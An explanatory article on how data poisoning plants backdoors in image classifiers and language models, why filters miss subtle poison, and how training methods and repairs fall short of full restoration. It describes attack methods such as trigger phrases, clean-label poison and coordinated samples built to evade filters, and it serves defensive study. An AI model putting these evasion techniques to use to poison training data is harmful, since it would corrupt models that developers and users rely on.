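# Detecting and removing data poisoning in AI models, and why repaired models are not fully restored

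## What data poisoning does to a model, and what full restoration would mean

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI model learns from. An attacker adds training examples, or alters existing ones, so that the finished model either performs worse or misbehaves when a hidden signal appears in its input. The attacker acts before or during training and may never access the deployed model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Since then, researchers have poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware scanners and large language models.

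A defender who discovers poisoned training data has to find out how it changed the model, undo those changes, and decide when the model counts as repaired. That decision depends on how poisoning works.

### How poisoned samples change a model

A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and most image classifiers, contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network batches of examples, computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The correct output is a label such as "cat" for an image classifier, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text for a language model. The final weights result from the combined effect of all the examples.

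A poisoned sample, meaning one training example that an attacker has added or altered, pulls on the weights in the same way as a clean one. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe the result as a change in what training optimises: the procedure still minimises average error, but the average now includes the attacker's examples. If the poisoned share of the data is ε, the training loss becomes

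L = (1 − ε) × L(clean) + ε × L(poison)

and the weights settle on a compromise between the two terms.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) calculated how much that compromise harms a model. When both losses are smooth and the clean data have a well-defined optimum, a small poison fraction ε moves the weights in proportion to ε but generally raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε², because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. When they trained language models, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent varied with model size and length of training. They measured general language quality in those runs and used more poison than a backdoor attack needs.

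Data poisoning can have a small effect on a model's average behavior but a large effect on its behavior for specific inputs. Suppose a rare phrase occurs in a few hundred poisoned documents and nowhere else in the training data. Those documents are a tiny share of the data, but they are the model's only evidence about that phrase.

### What attackers aim for

Some attackers poison data to lower a model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it can make the model useless. In one early demonstration, researchers added messages to a spam filter's training data that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail.

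Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs. For example, a malware author might want a scanner to label one program as harmless while still catching all other malware.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, an image pattern or a topic. In BadNets, which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack (2017), an image classifier learned to assign any picture with a small added patch to a class the attacker chose.

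The difference matters to a defender because ordinary testing reveals some of these attacks and misses others. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared wrong labels with a backdoor. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, and again on 8,000 images of clothing, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the samples poisoned. Wrong labels on 20% of the digits cut the accuracy of one classifier, logistic regression, from 90.05% to 83.00%, while a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one percentage point. With a backdoor planted in 5% of the digits, the random forest scored 94.80% on ordinary images, against 94.75% without poison, and put every triggered image into the attacker's class. Across all eighteen backdoor conditions, the attack worked on at least 96.67% of triggered images.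 The models were small, the trigger was conspicuous and the poisoning rates were high, so the exact figures do not carry over to large systems, but larger experiments show the same contrast.

Availability poisoning therefore tends to be noticeable, and NIST notes that developers can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance metrics. The samples responsible are harder to find because, as Wang and Luan point out, they may look statistically similar to clean data even when their combined effect is obvious.

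### Wrong labels and right labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides attacks into dirty-label and clean-label. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned example has the wrong label, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. In a clean-label attack, the label looks right to a human annotator, but the attacker has altered the picture so that the model links the label to the wrong features.

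Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can supply content but cannot control how it is labelled. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus signatures then determine the label. These attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but they defeat the most obvious check, which is to have people look for mislabelled items. The clean-label distinction fits language models only loosely, because a document in a training corpus has no separate label. Each token serves as the correct answer for the text before it, and a poisoned document may read like any other.

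### Where poison enters

The largest training sets come from web pages that nobody has read individually. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change between the day a maintainer lists it and the day a developer downloads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which use a published digital fingerprint of each file to confirm that it has not changed. These checks can detect content that was replaced after it was listed, but not content that was already poisoned at that point.

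Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. By January 2026, a campaign was openly attempting one. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the campaign asks website owners to serve faulty computer code to the crawlers that collect training data. It was unclear how many sites would take part and how easily AI companies could filter out the code.

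Attackers can also poison a model after pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task or teach it to follow instructions. NIST notes that developers may deliberately collect instruction data and human feedback from large numbers of people, any of whom could be an attacker.

A third way in is through weights that somebody else has trained. Many developers start from such weights, and a backdoor in them can persist through the developer's own fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security analysis, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two routes for hijacking coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. A developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint may have no training data to screen.

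### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion weights, or parameters, might train on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of its data would take 260 million tokens of planted text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every configuration three times with different random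 seeds. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, they compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked in the largest model even though it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

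The constancy across model sizes is approximate. In curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the four models ended much closer together.

Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. The backdoor's success depended largely on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise made little difference to the attack's success. Models mostly behaved normally when a phrase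 only resembled the trigger, so a defender who guesses almost the right phrase may see nothing wrong. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples.

The same rule may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from pretraining data can survive clean later training. After pretraining alone, their poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

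### Measuring the damage and the detectors

Four figures recur in research on poisoning, and invented numbers are enough to show how they work.

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. A classifier that labels 1,880 of 2,000 untampered photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 94%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,800 photographs and the model puts 1,746 of them into the attacker's class, the rate is 97%. Khan and Abusaqer leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class, since a correct answer there would look like a successful attack. Even a clean model will put a few triggered photographs into that class by mistake, so the sensible baseline is a clean model's rate on the same photographs rather than zero.

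The other two figures describe a detector that searches for poison. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. If 100 of 10,000 training samples are poisoned, a detector that flags 90 of them and 198 of the 9,900 clean samples has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Fewer than a third of the 288 flagged samples are poisoned, and ten poisoned samples stay in the data. When poison is rarer, the poisoned share of flagged items is much smaller. In a corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the same detector would flag about two million clean documents and 225 poisoned ones.

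### Three standards of restoration

The weakest standard is that the model regains its ordinary accuracy, which anyone with a clean test set can check. Meeting this standard is almost no evidence that a backdoor is gone, because the backdoor may never have lowered accuracy. The random forest that responded to the trigger every time would have met it before any repair began.

A stronger standard is that the attack no longer works, meaning its success rate falls to what it would be on a clean model. To check this, the tester needs the trigger or a good reconstruction of it, and the result holds only for the triggers tested.

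Full restoration means that the repaired model matches the never-poisoned model, the one that the same training would have produced without the poisoned samples. Halder and colleagues measured damage with a similar comparison, pairing each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of training text and training schedule, and reporting the relative difference in performance on clean text. A workable standard for a match is that the repaired model differs from never-poisoned models no more than they differ from one another, on ordinary inputs, on triggered inputs and in how it responds to further training. The weights need not be identical, since two clean training runs with different random seeds also produce different weights. The response to further training matters because a repair can leave a residual backdoor, meaning whatever remains of the backdoor in the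 weights after the attack success rate has fallen.

In an experiment, researchers can build a poisoned model and a never-poisoned version of it, then compare them. The owner of a poisoned model usually has no never-poisoned version, and would use it instead if there were one.

A hypothetical case shows how much the standards differ. An insurer trains a classifier to sort photographs of damaged cars by severity. An attacker has added photographs to the training data. Some have wrong labels, which lower the classifier's accuracy. Others pair a certain windscreen sticker with the label "write-off", which creates a backdoor. The insurer's engineers attempt two repairs.

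| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on night photographs | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after brief training on 20 triggered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 94% | 90% | 1% | 6% |
| Poisoned | 88% | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| After first repair | 94% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| After second repair | 94% | 84% | 1% | 91% |

The engineers first try to repair the model by training it further on photographs they have checked by hand. Clean accuracy returns to 94%, but the sticker still works on 96% of photographs, so anyone who looked only at clean accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model was restored.

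The engineers use purification for the second repair, which changes a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor without retraining from scratch. The sticker now does nothing, and the model meets the first two standards but fails the third. It loses six points on night photographs, but these make up so little of the test set that the average barely changes. The last column shows the result of a retuning test, in which the engineers briefly train the model on a few triggered examples to see whether the backdoor returns faster than a clean model would learn it. After twenty photographs, the backdoor has returned almost completely, while the never-poisoned model has hardly begun to learn it.

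### The defender's steps in order

Defence begins before training, when the developer filters the data for poisoned samples. Some poison will get through, so the developer can also choose training methods that limit how much a small group of samples can change the model. After training, the defender inspects the model for a hidden backdoor. If there is one, the repair depends on what the defender knows. A defender who knows which samples were poisoned can use unlearning, which updates the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Purification is the option for a defender who does not know even the trigger. The defender then tests the repair and decides whether to keep the repaired model, roll back to an earlier version or retrain on cleaned data. A developer who has only downloaded the model starts at the inspection and often lacks the data needed to retrain.

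## Screening training data before the model learns from it

Developers can screen training data by checking where it came from and what it contains. Provenance checks show who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Content filters score each sample for how suspicious it looks, and the developer discards samples whose scores pass a chosen threshold.

### Hashes and source records

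The simplest provenance check discards any downloaded file whose cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, differs from the one the maintainer published when listing it. Changing one pixel or one letter produces a different hash, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that the check fully protects against an attacker who swaps content after the listing. It also discards clean data, because a website that resizes a picture changes its hash. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep those pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash. Only two of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined came with cryptographic hashes at the time.

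*Trainwreck* (2023), a study of poison that lowers the accuracy of image classifiers, recommends comparing the hashes of the training files with those of a trusted copy. It warns that the hash function has to be strong, because with a weak one such as MD5, an attacker may be able to make an altered file match the original's hash.

A match proves only that a file is the one the published hash describes. *Caleta* (2026), which presents software for checking locally run language models, points out that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash. If an attacker can replace both a file and the list of hashes, the altered file will pass the check. Digital signatures make this harder because the attacker would also need the maintainer's private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a signature lets users verify that nobody tampered with a file on its way to them.

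A developer who learns that a data source contained poison can use training records to work out which models used it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a record of each training run and tie it to the hash of the finished model. The record lists the datasets with their versions or hashes, the rule for sampling from them, the training code and the settings. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains models on a controlled platform, automatically hashes the data and the model, and signs the resulting record. That record is trustworthy only because users cannot run their own code during training, so the platform does not support custom training scripts.

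Like hashes, signed records cannot reveal poison that was there from the start. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) makes the same point about software generally: a signed record can establish how a file was built, but it is not proof that the system is safe. Records of origin are especially weak evidence of safety for web text, because a reputable site may host text that anyone can post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attackers could use public discussion pages to poison pretraining data at web scale. It also introduces a way to estimate how much planted text survives web crawling and the usual clean-up afterwards. Many datasets lack even basic records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative that documented licensing and attribution problems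 across widely used corpora.

### Distance from the class centre

Filters have to find poison in data whose provenance may be in perfect order. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe a simple one. The developer represents each sample as a list of numbers, such as the count of each word in an email, and averages the lists within each class to find the class centre. A sample's score is its distance from the centre of its own class:

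s(x, y) = ‖x − μ(y)‖

Here x is the sample's list of numbers, y is its label and μ(y) is the centre of that class. The developer discards a fixed share of each class, perhaps the 5% of samples farthest from the centre, and trains on the rest. The reasoning is that poison resembling clean data should have little effect on the model, so an attacker has to place it far from the clean data.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this filter and four others. One measures distance only along the line that joins two class centres, and another discards samples that a model trained on all the data fits badly. A third discards samples that lie outside the main directions of variation in the data, and a fourth discards those far from their nearest neighbours. The filters defeated all the existing attacks in the experiments. The researchers then designed poison to evade them. With the filters in place, adding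 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

Koh and colleagues attribute the result to coordination among the poisoned samples. A nearest-neighbour filter flags a sample that sits alone, but a handful of poisoned samples placed close together are one another's neighbours, so each looks normal. The class centre is harder to shift, since a 3% share of the data barely moves it. But an attacker who knows roughly where the distance threshold lies can still keep every poisoned sample inside it and place them where they do the most damage. Outlier detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as natural noise, but a single attacker may have planned all the poisoned samples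 together.

### Features that a model has learned

A small sticker changes few of an image's pixels, so comparing raw pixels is a poor way to detect it. A network trained on poisoned data responds strongly to the sticker because the sticker predicts the attacker's label so well. Two filters from 2018 use this response to find the poison. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, identifies the poisoned examples from the model's internal activity, removes them, and trains again. Researchers still use both filters as baselines.

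*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. The network may label one picture a speed limit sign because it shows a speed limit, and another because it shows a stop sign with the attacker's sticker. The developer runs every training sample through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers its units produce just before the final answer. The developer then groups the samples by label, compresses each sample's activations to about ten numbers, and splits each group into two clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means.

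K-means always produces two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer still has to determine whether either one is poisoned. The most reliable test in these experiments was to train a new model without one cluster and then use it to classify the excluded samples. If it classified most of the excluded samples labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster was poisoned. Comparing the clusters' sizes is quicker but less reliable. When 15% of a class of digits was poison, the clusters split 15 to 85, while clean classes usually split more evenly. But the most uneven clean classes split 30 to 70, almost exactly the same as a class of road signs with 30% poison.

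When 10% of the handwritten digits were poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also separated the two perfectly in road signs and in film reviews that carried a fixed signature. The poisoned samples in these tests had conspicuous triggers and wrong labels, and made up at least a tenth of the affected class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtler triggers, such as a single altered pixel, can leave poisoned and clean samples poorly separated in the network's features.

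Spectral signatures, the method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed, replace the clusters with one direction. For each class, the developer records every sample's feature vector, which is its list of activations at a late layer, and subtracts the class average from it. The centred vectors form a matrix with one row per sample. The matrix's top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the samples vary most. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

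score(i) = ((r(i) − r̄) · v)²

where r(i) is the feature vector of sample i and r̄ is the class average. The developer removes the samples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples expected, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose, for example, that a class has ten samples with two features each. Four clean samples lie at (0, 1), four more at (0, −1), and two poisoned samples at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), so the centred vectors are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the clean samples and (4, 0) for the poisoned ones. Their squares add up to 40 along the first feature and 8 along the second, so v points along the first feature. Each clean sample scores 1 and each poisoned sample scores 16. A developer who expected at most two poisoned samples would remove three, losing one clean sample along with the poison.

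Tran, Li and Mądry tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, to one class. In their main results, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's rate. The filter left the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well. In a run where the trigger had worked 74.2% of the time, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, while none remained where it had worked more than 97% of the time. This makes sense because the filter can detect only patterns that the network has learned to use.

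Tran and colleagues also proved when the separation must succeed. If ε is the poisoned share of a class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned features in any direction, the method works when

‖μ(clean) − μ(poison)‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The two averages must therefore be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The constants are loose and the method can work when the condition fails, but the averages need to be further apart when the poison is rarer.

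The developer also has to guess how many samples are poisoned. Because any class might be the target, the procedure removes the same number of samples from each. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 500 poisoned images means discarding 750 from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and closely resembled their class. The researchers specified the class to examine, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and set the filter to flag 135. It found no poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one. Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code. For these models, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success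 rate.

### Comparison with a few verified samples

A developer who has already confirmed a few poisoned samples can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues published a filter that does this in *SAGE* (October 2026). For CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

The developer first trains a feature extractor, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, on a separate dataset. Training places images of the same class close together, and the poison has no influence on it. The extractor then measures the similarity between each unverified image and the 22 verified ones. Each image's score is a weighted average:

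p(i) = Σ w(i, j) g(j) / Σ w(i, j), with w(i, j) = exp(τ × similarity(i, j))

The sums run over the verified reference images j, and g(j) is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one. τ, which the extractor learns in training, controls how much the closest matches dominate. The developer removes an image when its score is at least 0.5. Clean references outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, so an image reaches that score only when the average poisoned reference has at least ten times the weight of the average clean one.

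Han and colleagues first tested the filter against attacks that use correctly labelled poisoned images to make a model misclassify one chosen image, with no trigger. In every setting on CIFAR-10, the filter found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attack success rate, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of the 250 poisoned images, and the success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

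The number of images removed matters as much as the success rate. EPIC, a filter that drops samples that affect training differently from the others, matched SAGE's 5% success rate against one attack but discarded 20,174 images, compared with 897 for SAGE.

Backdoors were harder to remove. The table gives the attack success rates that Han and colleagues measured for four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each planted in 1% of the training images. SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures, estimates the spread of the clean data more robustly.

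| Backdoor | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three, so a filter's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will stop another. SAGE was more consistent, but the attacks still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered images, which is a serious failure rate. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but it removed so much data that the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly.

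SAGE also requires someone to find the first poisoned samples. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. When Han and colleagues picked the clean references at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test SAGE with a poisoned image in the verified clean set, or against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisoned samples unlike one another.

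Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, take a more conventional approach and train a classifier to tell poisoned images from clean ones, using features from an existing model. They evaluated it on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. They trained each version on between 10% and 50% of the data, so the classifier needs far more labelled examples than SAGE does. To show the scale at which developers now collect images, they cite a public benchmark that starts from 12.8 billion image-text pairs. SAGE takes four minutes to check 50,000 small images on one graphics card. At that rate, checking 12.8 billion images would take almost two years on one card, or about a day on 700.

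### Filters for text

Text filters have no class labels to compare, so they rely more on wording and meaning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested the main kinds of text filter on data for fine-tuning language models in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026).

One word-frequency filter counts how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, divides the first count by the second, and flags samples containing words with unusually high ratios. If a made-up trigger word occurs 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference data, the filter treats the zero count as 1, so the ratio is 500. Its developers set the basic version's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset.

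The second kind of filter uses a language model as a judge. In the basic version, the judge reads 1,000 samples, lists any suspicious themes and removes the samples that match them. In a stronger version, the researchers give the judge a full description of the attack, including its target, which a real defender would not have.

Paraphrasing uses another language model to rewrite every answer in the dataset, including the clean ones, in the hope that poison which depends on exact wording will stop working. Because the method does not flag any answers as poisoned, it has no true or false positive rate, and the developer has to train a model on the rewritten data to find out whether it worked.

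The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught 100% of the samples that carried an ordinary backdoor's rare trigger string. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean samples, while the judge flagged 6.0% of them, mostly because they contained other kinds of objectionable content. On a different published attack, even a word-frequency filter tuned to the poison found no poisoned samples, while a judge told about the attack found all of them.

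Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences. These included paraphrasing, activation clustering, spectral signatures, a control that removed a random tenth of the samples, and two versions each of the word-frequency and judge filters. On subtler poison, no word-frequency or judge filter detected more than 6% of the poisoned samples, and none of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently.

### Why subtle poison gets through

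A detection rate of 6% is close to no detection, because the filters flagged clean samples about as often. On an unpoisoned dataset, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%.

When filters miss poisoned samples, the most likely reason is that each sample carries very little of the signal. Suppose, as an invented example, that poison shifts some measurable property of a text by one twentieth of a standard deviation. A filter that flags the most extreme 5% of clean texts would flag about 5.5% of the poisoned ones. But a model trained on 10,000 poisoned texts learns from all of them together, and their average would lie five standard errors from the clean average, which is easy to detect. A defender who knew which property to measure, and had clean data for comparison, could tell that the dataset was poisoned, but not which texts to remove.

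One experiment fits this account. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on known samples of the same poison, and it sorted texts into five categories with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped only one of the four attacks. But the explanation is incomplete. Several of the failed filters did compare samples across the whole dataset, and the researchers say it is still an open question which features are responsible. Their main datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned samples, which is hard for any method that looks for a suspicious minority.

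Poison can also escape detection when it is a small minority of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers ran each of three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, and also had a language model judge quality. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary material on the subject.

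The problem also affects models other than language models. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), poisoning attacks on malware detectors still succeeded 82.14% of the time on average under the strongest of six defences. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict a number, such as a house price. In its tests, most existing defences against the stealthiest poison left the model less accurate than no defence at all, although the paper's new filter did better.

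### What a good filter leaves behind

A filter that works as intended can still leave enough poisoned documents to affect the model. If a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 2,500 poisoned ones, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would miss 250 of them and wrongly flag 9,975 clean documents.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,500 | 997,500 | 1,000,000 |
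| Flagged | 2,250 | 9,975 | 12,225 |
| Remaining | 250 | 987,525 | 987,775 |

About 18% of the flagged documents are poisoned (2,250 of 12,225). The false alarms remove only 1% of the clean data, which is usually an acceptable loss. The 250 poisoned documents that the filter misses are a bigger worry. They make up just 0.025% of the corpus, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to implant a backdoor, while 100 were too few. The filter may therefore fail to stop the attack even though it removes 90% of the poison.

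A filter needs a true positive rate of 96% to reduce 2,500 poisoned documents to 100. The developer could lower the threshold so that the filter flags more documents. If that raised the true positive rate to 97% and the false positive rate to 10%, 75 poisoned documents would remain, and the developer would lose 99,750 clean ones. Alternatively, the developer could use two filters. If each caught 90% of the poisoned documents and their misses were unrelated, the first would leave 250 and the second would reduce that to 25. But documents that evade one filter because they read like ordinary text may well evade the other for the same reason.

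The effect of the poisoned samples that a filter misses depends on the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE removed half of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell by two thirds. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the poison's success depended on its share of the dataset, whereas the success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number of poisoned samples. A developer who does not know what kind of poison is in the data therefore cannot tell from the filter's detection rate alone whether too few poisoned samples remain for the attack to work.

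## Training methods that limit what poison can do

A developer who expects some poison to pass the filters can change the training procedure. Some methods use each sample's loss during training to help identify the poisoned ones. Others limit the influence of every sample, so the developer does not need to find the poison. The 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists both kinds among the main defences, although several of the methods are more than five years old.

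### Trimmed loss

Trimmed-loss training discards the samples that the model fits worst. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, first train a model on all the data and compute its loss on every sample. They keep a fixed share α of the samples, those with the lowest losses, and train a new model on them. The new model's losses on the whole dataset, including the discarded samples, determine which samples to keep in the next round. Repeating these steps is an approximate way to solve

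minimise Σ loss(θ, i) over the weights θ and the subset S, where i runs over S and S contains αn samples

Here n is the size of the dataset. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the procedure alternates between choosing samples and training.

The method depends on the model fitting clean samples sooner than bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi observed this in the early epochs (passes through the data) in four settings with corrupted data. For linear models where only the outputs are wrong, they also proved that each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, apart from an error due to noise. The proof requires the clean share of the data to be large enough and α to be below it, so the developer has to estimate that share.

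In one test of trimmed-loss training, 30% of the CIFAR-10 images had wrong labels, with each class always mislabelled as the same other class. Ordinary training reached 73.47% accuracy and trimmed-loss training 87.08%, compared with 90.72% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images. Trimmed-loss training took eight rounds, four of them cut short. A smaller test used about 250 poisoned images to plant backdoors, and each round of training kept 98% of the data. The attack success rate fell from at least 96.3% to at most 1.3% in all four runs, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. Each round discarded 2% of CIFAR-10, or 1,000 images, at least 750 of which were clean.

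Losing clean samples matters more when they have something in common. Suppose that 2% of an insurer's photographs show cars at night, and the model fits them badly because it has seen so few. A developer who trims 5% of the data might remove nearly all of them. The next model would then train without night photographs, its losses on them would stay high, and the following round would discard them again. Shen and Sanghavi did not measure the effect on rare examples, but they tested excessive trimming. On 3,000 handwritten digits with 10% wrong labels, ordinary training scored 92.35%. Discarding 25% of the data, 15 percentage points more than necessary, reduced the score to 90.62%.

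### Anti-backdoor learning

A backdoor can also be easier to learn than the ordinary task, because one conspicuous trigger always predicts the same label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned. The loss on poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. Trimmed loss would keep such poison and discard difficult clean images.

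The amount of poison may explain why the two studies disagree. Shen and Sanghavi used about 250 poisoned images, while Li and colleagues used about 5,000 and found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster as their share rises. A developer who does not know how much poison is present therefore cannot be sure whether to distrust the samples with the highest or the lowest losses.

Li and colleagues distrust the lowest. Simply removing low-loss samples works badly, because many clean samples also reach a low loss, so their method first widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the training procedure minimises

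L₁ = average of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on one sample and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. If a sample's loss is 0.8, the procedure reduces it as usual. If the loss is 0.3, the sign is negative and the procedure pushes the loss back up. Clean samples tend to hover around the threshold, while many poisoned samples fall below it too quickly for the correction to hold them. After epoch 20, the developer isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest losses. The remaining epochs minimise

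L₂ = average loss on the other samples − average loss on the isolated samples

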